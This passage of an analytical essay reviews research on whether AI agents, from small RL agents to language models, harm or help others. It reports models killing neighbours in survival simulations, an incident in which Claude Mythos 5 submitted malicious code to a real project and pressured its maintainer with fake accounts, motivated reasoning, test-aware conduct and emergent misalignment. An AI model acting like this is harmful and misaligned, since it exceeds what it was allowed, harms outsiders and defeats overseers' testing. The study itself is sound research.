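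Wang and colleagues inspected the shared networks that worked best. In Cleanup, the networks seem simply to have made other agents' rewards rewarding. The networks for Harvest were more complex, with two large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because an agent there also had to stop others from taking too much. The researchers didn't write these preferences by hand, but they did give every agent accurate information about the others' rewards, and in the last row of the table they selected for the welfare of the group. Regard for others evolved only where the selection procedure favoured it.

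### Judging others by one's own reward

Outside a simulation, nobody can read another agent's reward. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, had agents estimate it instead, using a method that resembles Yoshida and Man's decoder. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what happens to it, then applies the same prediction to what it sees happening to others, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The estimates go into a standard social term, such as simple benevolence or inequity aversion.

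One of the games, Escape Room, tests unrewarded help unusually clearly. In the five-agent version, a door opens only if at least three agents pull a lever in the same step. Each puller loses 1 and each agent waiting at the door gains 10, so the best total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Agents with no social term never learned to pull the lever. Benevolent and inequity-averse agents reached the maximum, whether they estimated the other agents' rewards or had access to the true ones.

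However, the same agents always pulled the lever. Mohamed and colleagues then gave the agents a record of who had done well in past episodes, which spread the task more widely but cut the total to about a quarter of the maximum. The work was also divided unevenly in Cleanup. The most productive group, benevolent agents that knew one another's true rewards, collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest members did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that estimated one another's rewards shared both the work and the apples almost equally, and collected about 12 per cent fewer apples.

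The results in Harvest are less consistent. Benevolent agents using estimated rewards harvested twice as much as purely self-interested ones. But inequity-averse agents with access to the true rewards finished with a total of −1,935, because they either fired at one another or almost stopped picking apples. On a measure that combines the size of the harvest with how evenly agents share it, a control group whose reward took no account of other agents scored highest. Some of the apparent benefits of social preferences in this game may therefore not come from regard for others.

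Mohamed and colleagues' agents no longer need to be told how others are doing, but their objective still includes a term that makes them care about it.

### A penalty measured in people

Researchers usually choose the strength of a social term by trial and error. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to measure it in people. They used data from 40 volunteers who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and rated their happiness during the task. A partner's bad result lowered the volunteer's happiness slightly more when the volunteer had made the choice than when the partner had. Mehta and Shah used the difference, 1.118, as the weight of guilt.

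They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task, in which the agents took turns choosing for both. If the chooser picked the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average payoff, the chooser lost an amount equal to the shortfall times the weight. Agents chose the safe payment 10.1 per cent of the time with a weight of zero, 15.0 per cent with 0.5, 39.8 per cent with 1 and 45.9 per cent with 1.118. The volunteers chose it 48.4 per cent of the time.

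The close match with people is weak evidence for the estimate of 1.118. Its standard error was 7.39, over six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with no guilt (p = 0.44). Each condition also used only one training run, which makes it hard to tell whether 1.118 works better than 1. The broader result, that agents became more careful as the penalty grew, is more believable.

The guilt-prone agents did not clearly help their partners. The selfish pair earned the most in total, 22.7 per episode against 18.4 for the guilt-prone pair, and the guilt penalty is too small to account for the whole gap. Both players face the same lotteries, so caution lowered the partner's average payoff as well as the chooser's. Guilt also protected partners from bad results, so whether it left them better off depends on how much they disliked risk.

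### When behaviour hides the reward

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, express an agent's regard for others as a single weight, λ, much like w in the forager example. In a group of n agents, agent i's reward is

rᵢ + λ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ

where the sum covers the others' own rewards. If every agent has a λ of −1, the rewards of the group sum to zero, so one agent can gain only if others lose.

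Villin and Dimitrakakis tried to infer agents' motives from their behaviour. They proved that observing one group is not enough to determine what its members want for themselves, even if λ is known. Observing the same agents in several different groups can largely determine this. An agent may therefore look altruistic, or indifferent to others, for reasons that observers can't identify from one group. Researchers can check artificial agents more directly by reading the objective that the designers gave them.

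### The agent and its pet

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, reject the idea that behaviour aims at reward. Their agents try to keep as many different futures open as possible, and eat or avoid danger only because a dead agent has no options. At each step, an agent values

a · H(its actions) + b · H(the next state)

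where a and b are weights and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Entropy is zero when only one thing can happen and ln n when n things are equally likely. The first term favours having many actions to choose from, and the second favours situations in which it is hard to predict what comes next.

In one experiment, such an agent shares a space with a "pet" that moves at random. The agent can use a lever in a corner to open or close a fence that, when closed, confines only the pet. The fence was open about half the time when b was 0 and nearly all the time when b was 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, because the agent gave up some freedom to use the lever and its pet gained freedom to move.

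The objective doesn't include the pet's welfare, but the agent seeks unpredictability in the state, which includes the pet's position. If the agent's own moves always succeed, as they seem to, the second term measures only how unpredictably the pet moves. On open floor, the pet has nine equally likely moves, counting staying put, which gives an entropy of ln 9, or about 2.2. Beside a wall or a closed fence, it has six, which gives about 1.8. Opening the fence therefore raises the agent's score. The weight b serves the same purpose as the weight w on a companion's gain in the forager example, although b enters through the description of the state.

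Knowing where the pet was did not lead the agent to help it. With b at 0, the pet's position was still part of the agent's state, but the lever was just one more action to vary, which explains why the fence was open half the time. The same paper describes a mouse whose state includes the position of a cat. With b again at 0, the mouse lured the cat around an obstacle to get to the food. Like Yoshida and Man's possessors that could see their partner's hunger, these agents had information about another agent but nothing to gain or lose from how it fared.

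The stake that b creates is also odd. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that b has no effect where every outcome is certain. It would give the agent no extra reason to open the fence for a pet that always took the same path to its food bowl, but it would give the agent a reason to release a leaf blowing about at random. In another of their experiments, agents with a positive b were drawn to a room where every step led somewhere random.

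The agent gave up neither food nor safety for its pet, so helping required little sacrifice. The researchers calculated its best policy from the known rules of the world, so it did not learn to open the fence by trial and error. The result is therefore weak evidence of how readily an agent would learn to help.

### Widening another agent's choices

The second claimed exception is *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), in which Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques tried to train agents to help others without knowing the others' goals. They reasoned that almost any goal is easier to reach from a position with many options. They trained a "leader" to pursue its own reward, then fixed its policy and trained a helper to maximise the leader's choice, measured by the number or variety of states the leader could reach.

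Training helpers to give the leader more choice worked in several settings. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open, and a helper that was far-sighted enough learned to do it. In another, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper earned nothing for apples, yet the leader collected about as many as it did with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers. They protected it better than helpers that shared the leader's reward, probably because the leader's choice changes at every moment, whereas a reward for not being caught gives feedback only when a pursuer catches the leader.

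The environment gave the helpers no reward, and nobody showed them what to do. But they had an internal reward, which measured only the options open to another agent. Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted some versions of the measure so that variety in the helper's own actions would not count. This reward depends more purely on another agent than Yoshida and Man's coupling, in which an agent's own hunger counted twice as much as its partner's. It also makes helping easy, because the helper has no needs of its own to sacrifice.

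In one of their own tests, the apple was at the end of a dead-end passage that the leader could enter without help. Some short-sighted helpers blocked the entrance because the leader would have few options in a dead end. Helpers that looked further ahead stayed out of the way. A helper may therefore cause harm even when its reward is based entirely on another agent, if that reward measures the wrong thing.

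### Could an agent acquire the concern by itself?

In both claimed exceptions, the designers had made the other agent's freedom count in the objective from the start. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that an agent could develop such a concern without being given it. They propose agents whose bodies can fail and die, and which try to keep control over a wide range of possible futures. They suggest two ways such agents might come to care.

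An agent that depends on others to keep its own options open has reason to protect them because they are useful, just as a brewer has reason to look after yeast. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may seek short-term advantage by restricting others, but expect this to backfire in the long run.

The other suggestion is that an agent with imperfect control over its body has to learn which parts of the world belong to it, and might come to count a companion that reliably acts in step with it as part of itself. It would then protect the companion's future along with its own. This coupling would be like Yoshida and Man's, except that the agent would have learned it.

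Christov-Moore and colleagues argue for this but do not test it experimentally. The closest evidence comes from Yoshida and Man's third simulated world, where agents could be injured, die and rescue one another, and did not learn to help unless their drives were coupled. But those agents sought a steady energy level rather than a wide range of possible futures, and the program fixed in advance which energy counted as each agent's own, so their sense of self could not expand.

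A proper test would let vulnerable agents learn for themselves what belongs to their own body while they cooperate with a companion. The experimenter would then make the companion useless, make removing it and protecting it equally easy, and see which the agents did.

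## Do language-model agents attack more readily than they help?

Yoshida and Man's agents knew nothing when training began, so any help they gave a partner had to come from their reward. A language model has already been trained in two stages before it enters a simulated world. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of human writing, in which people both harm and help one another. The second, post-training, uses chosen examples and rewards to make it behave like one particular character, usually a helpful assistant. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothesis called the persona selection model, according to which pretraining gives a model the ability to simulate many characters, and post-training brings out one of them and refines it.

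If the hypothesis is right, a language model can already produce both cruel and kind behaviour before anyone tests it, and experiments show which of the two a situation brings out. Byrnes exempts today's language models from his prediction of ruthlessness for a similar reason. An agent in Gathering learned to shoot over millions of steps, but a language-model agent is usually not trained further during a simulation, so its first attack or gift reflects its earlier training and the wording of the prompt. Researchers have to train the model further to find out how much training each behaviour takes and how long it lasts.

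### Two starving agents

Few experiments let a language model choose between harming and helping. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that choice. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid and die when they run out of energy. Moving uses 2 units, staying put uses 1, and a food source provides 50. At each step the model receives a text description of its agent's surroundings and replies with a move. It can also choose another agent to attack, or one to share energy with and how much to give. An attack kills the target and transfers its energy to the attacker.

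Harm and help each take one short line of text here, so neither is harder to carry out, whereas shooting was harder in Gathering. Masumori and Ikegami set no goal in the prompt, but they warned the model that it would die without energy and mentioned that it could "attack and kill" others to get theirs. They saw similar behaviour with milder wordings in preliminary tests.

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of runs and both Gemini 2.5 models in 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 per cent of runs. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence to the prompt telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent.

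These percentages come from very few runs. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages confirm that there were six. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, shared 0.333 times per run on average, with a standard deviation of 0.816. If one run out of n contains x acts of sharing and the others contain none, the mean is x/n and the standard deviation is x/√n, so dividing the second by the first gives √n. Here the result is 2.45, which is √6. As counts out of six, the results are:

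| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All, out of 48** | **11** | **6** | **4** | **11** |

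With the standard prompt, attacks were more common than sharing, but adding one sentence to the prompt made sharing more common. These totals depend heavily on which models Masumori and Ikegami included. Claude 3.5 Haiku accounts for 11 of the 17 runs with sharing, and five of the eight models never attacked with either prompt.

Results from only six runs can also depend heavily on chance. A model that attacks in four runs out of ten would make no attacks in six runs about 5 per cent of the time. Even the drop in GPT-4o's attacks from five to one could be due to chance, since a difference at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time if the extra sentence had no effect.

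### What a self-interested agent would have done

An agent with 20 units that stays still lasts about 20 steps. If it immediately kills its neighbour and takes the neighbour's 20 units, it lasts about 40. If it gives away 10 units, it loses 10 steps of life and its neighbour gains 10. Sharing is therefore altruism in Hamilton's sense, while attacking benefits the attacker, so comparing the number of attacks with the number of gifts is uneven in the same way as the earlier comparison between the gull and the ant.

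In the forager example, w is how much an agent values its neighbour's survival relative to its own. A gift of 10 units changes the giver's score by −10 + 10w, so it is worthwhile only if w is above 1. An attack changes the attacker's score by 20 − 20w, which is positive whenever w is below 1, so any agent that values its own survival even slightly more than its neighbour's should attack.

Most of the models did not attack more readily than they helped. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared in 12 runs, and in many runs the two agents searched for food together until both died. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly gave energy away, although each gift helped the recipient no more than it hurt the giver. The simulation did not reward this care-like behaviour. It may come from real regard for the other agent's condition, or from a habit of generosity that post-training instilled and that ignores whether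 a gift does more good than harm.

GPT-4o behaved more like the self-interested agent. It told one victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But in a longer simulation of 1,000 steps, where food was available and up to 60 agents could live at once, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally. This difference resembles the effect of scarcity on the agents in Gathering, although GPT-4o had not trained in this world and must have acquired the pattern earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash also shared less when it attacked more.

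### A survival instinct?

Masumori and Ikegami's abstract overstates how general the results are. It reports attack rates of over 80 per cent "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that rate. Some results also conflict with their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, two of the larger models, never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro under the standard prompt.

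The researchers attribute the attacks to a survival instinct that the models absorbed from human writing. Another of their experiments casts doubt on this. They told single agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone and warned them that the poison would soon kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which killed its neighbour in half of the starving runs, headed for the treasure every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had given its energy away, and GPT-4o mostly avoided the poison. If a survival instinct explained the attacks, the models that attacked should have been the ones that avoided the poison.

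The effect of the word "game" also fits this explanation poorly. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the fall in GPT-4o's attacks as evidence that its aggression had been a genuine response to danger, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often in both conditions. In Gallego's version of Gathering, language models wrote combat routines for a game in which combat earned nothing. Models seem to differ in what they associate with a given description, and nobody can yet predict those associations from the description alone.

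A prompt can also assign an agent's moral character directly. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) placed language-model agents with different moral types in a simulated society. Killing was rare and occurred when resources were scarce. The killers were selfish agents that attacked first, reasoning that others like themselves would never share and were therefore a threat. Agents instructed to care about everyone did not treat others as threats and avoided such attacks, and the most cooperative types also had the most stable survival rates. The same kind of model can therefore behave either way, but because the researchers assigned the moral types, the result doesn't show which one a model would adopt without such instructions.

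Harm can also be milder than killing. In *The Energy Society* (2026), every word an agent generates uses some of the budget that keeps it running, and agents recommend actions to one another each day. When the agents were competing, some of this advice benefited the agent giving it.

### An attack on a real stranger

Killing a numbered agent on a grid may be weak evidence of how a model treats people, but an incident in July 2026 involved real people. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and that the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In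 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

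Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona", so it may have attacked because it did not realise the maintainer was a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run without an internet connection. In long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

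After about four insertions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it kept attacking at the same rate. Even with all 16 insertions, it attacked in every observed run. Ignorance about the victim therefore can't explain the attacks. Similarly, small agents could see a partner's hunger but didn't feed it, though Mythos 5 could also say why it should stop.

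A direct order had much more effect. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the fully edited summary, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still worrying, given how plain the instruction was. But the drop from every run to 3 in 25 suggests that the model's choices while it was working on the task depended on what it was permitted to do and very little on who would get hurt.

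The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more bad arguments than any other model they tested, including less capable models from the same company. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use such assistants. All the bad arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They suspect that training which rewards finishing the task produced this bias, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

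In September 2026, Anthropic had used the word "recklessness" for similar conduct in other incidents, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. That word is more accurate than "hostility" here, because nothing suggests that harming the maintainer was a goal in itself for Mythos 5, or that harming rivals was one for the agents in Gathering.

### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

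Other recent models behaved similarly in replays of the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question.

To see whether the behaviour occurred beyond this one case, they ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it by legitimate means. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that its written reasoning gave when it stopped short of doing so:

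| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
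| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might attack, and attack rates did rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. An agent may be peaceful only because attacking is too hard for it, as with the smaller networks in Gathering.

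Among Anthropic's models, the rates fell sharply after Mythos 5. The later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the drop came from better training or from this suspicion, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently otherwise. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32 per cent may instead overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

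These figures describe models that have already run out of legitimate options, a situation a little like Gathering when apples are scarce. As in Gathering, the models also had no way to help anyone they might attack. The experiment is much larger than Masumori and Ikegami's and uses current models, but it can't show whether those models harm more readily than they help.

### When narrow bad training spreads

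Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples, comes closer to testing how readily a model acquires each kind of behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. When the researchers asked whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

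The fault in the training data can be mundane. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. The original model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables. The fine-tuned model's first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Flawed examples are not enough by themselves to cause this change. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not show it, and neither did models trained on insecure code that was presented as educational. The educational code was just as unsafe, but it implied something different about its writer. Someone who gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious, while someone who provides it for a lesson is being helpful.

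That contrast fits the persona selection model, in which the examples bring out a character who would behave that way elsewhere too. But researchers disagree on the explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes accounts based on a hidden persona, on the intent that the data imply, and on the training process itself. It notes that the evidence for each comes from different models and data, so nobody has tested them against one another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to treating language models like people, and seeks an explanation in how similar the training data are to other material in the model's internal representations.

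Soligo et al., in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why a model doesn't simply learn to give bad advice on one subject. They showed that it can, but they had to add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that two versions of a model give to output x, and D is zero only when the versions agree. Adding such a penalty discourages fine-tuning from changing the model more than necessary. The general solution fitted the training examples better than the narrow one, held up better when the researchers disturbed it, and had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text.

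This is the most direct evidence that a language model can easily learn a harmful disposition, but it compares general harm with narrow harm. It would bear on whether aggression is easier to learn than care only if general kindness turned out to be harder to learn from narrow examples than general malice.

### When narrow good training spreads

Qureshi reports that Owain Evans, who took part in Betley's research, has suggested that the effects of good training may spread in the same way. Del Pinal and colleagues tested this on a small model, Mistral 7B, which they had first trained to help with any request. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test.

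Del Pinal and colleagues then used Constitutional AI, a form of deliberate character training. The helpful-only model answers a harmful request, such as a question about the best time of day to steal from a convenience store. A second model criticises and rewrites the answer using a written set of principles, the "constitution". Fine-tuning then trains the first model to give the rewritten answer. The researchers wrote four constitutions. Three were based on well-known ethical theories: consequentialism (acts are judged by their results), deontology (by moral rules) and virtue ethics (by what a person of good character would do). The fourth described an agent whose whole purpose was to serve humans.

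In the narrow test, a model received 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to requests about either harassment or illegal acts. It became safer on other subjects too. Even the worst of these models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than before. Some of the improvement was on subjects the researchers had removed from the examples, such as weapons in the harassment set and misinformation in the illegal-acts set.

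The training also changed the moral views the models expressed, as well as their tendency to refuse requests. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics and deference to authority. A model trained on consequentialist answers to one kind of request agreed more with consequentialist statements in general, and deontological training had the opposite effect. Training on the character devoted to serving humans had the least clear effect on agreement with the statements. That character was also the least safe of the four after training on a broad range of requests, perhaps because an agent whose role is to obey has less reason to refuse a harmful request.

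Comparing the 56 points with the results on emergent misalignment doesn't show that goodness spreads at least as easily as harm, because the models behaved too differently before training. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers nearly all the time, so it had little room to get worse, while GPT-4o was a well-behaved assistant with little room to improve. Each was trained in the direction in which it had more room to change. A fair comparison would start with a model that gave harmful answers about half the time, train one copy on bad answers and another on the same number of good answers about the same subject, and measure how much each copy changed on other subjects.

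In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5 per cent of the data in a reinforcement-learning run with conversations that rewarded fifteen beneficial traits. They compared the resulting model with one that had received the same amount of training without the replacement. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

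Beneficial training, like bad training, affected behavior well beyond the subject it covered. A model whose beneficial examples were all about health improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming tasks. When the training left out all conversations on health and science, the model still improved on nine of ten health tests.

### Refusing, helping and caring

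Neither experiment measures care as defined here. Del Pinal and colleagues' safety test counts harmful answers, so a model can get a perfect score by refusing to answer, which is like leaving the neighbour alone in Gathering. Jagadeesh and colleagues' traits are mostly forms of honesty, caution, fairness and openness to correction. In one example, a good answer tells a blogger that the model can't verify a medical study it had cited earlier. Their model also scored higher on two tests of mental health support, which is closer to looking after someone (0.479 against 0.385 and 0.519 against 0.463).

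But a chatbot has no food to share and no safety to risk when it supports a distressed user, so even excellent support lacks the sacrifice that the definition of care-like behaviour requires. Claude 3.5 Haiku's gifts of energy to a starving neighbour meet the definition better, because the agent needed energy to stay in the simulation. Research on emergent misalignment has a similar limitation as evidence of aggression. The model that wrote a list starting with robbing a bank gave bad advice, but it attacked nobody. Both lines of research mainly measure what a model says, which can differ greatly from what it does, as Mythos 5's conduct shows.

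### Which kind of training lasts?

Good training early on can improve a model's usual conduct, but it doesn't seem to protect the model against later bad training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied what four models learned about AI during pretraining. The model that received extra text about well-behaved AI systems had much lower rates of misalignment at first. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and every one developed emergent misalignment.

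Jagadeesh and colleagues took a model that had been through beneficial reinforcement learning and trained it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Its scores on alignment tests fell less than the comparison model's. Prompts that encouraged bad behaviour also affected it less, although prompts that encouraged good behaviour still worked. The researchers have not established why. The cause could be the use of rewards, the realistic dilemmas in the conversations, or the fact that the reinforcement learning came after pretraining.

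Much less is known about how long acquired malice lasts. Del Pinal and colleagues' source model changed a lot after 500 safe answers on one subject, but it had learned only to help with any request, not to be malicious. The counterpart to Jagadeesh and colleagues' test would take a model like the one that recommended robbing a bank, fine-tune it on good advice about one subject, and count how many examples it needs before it stops recommending crimes in its answers about everything else.
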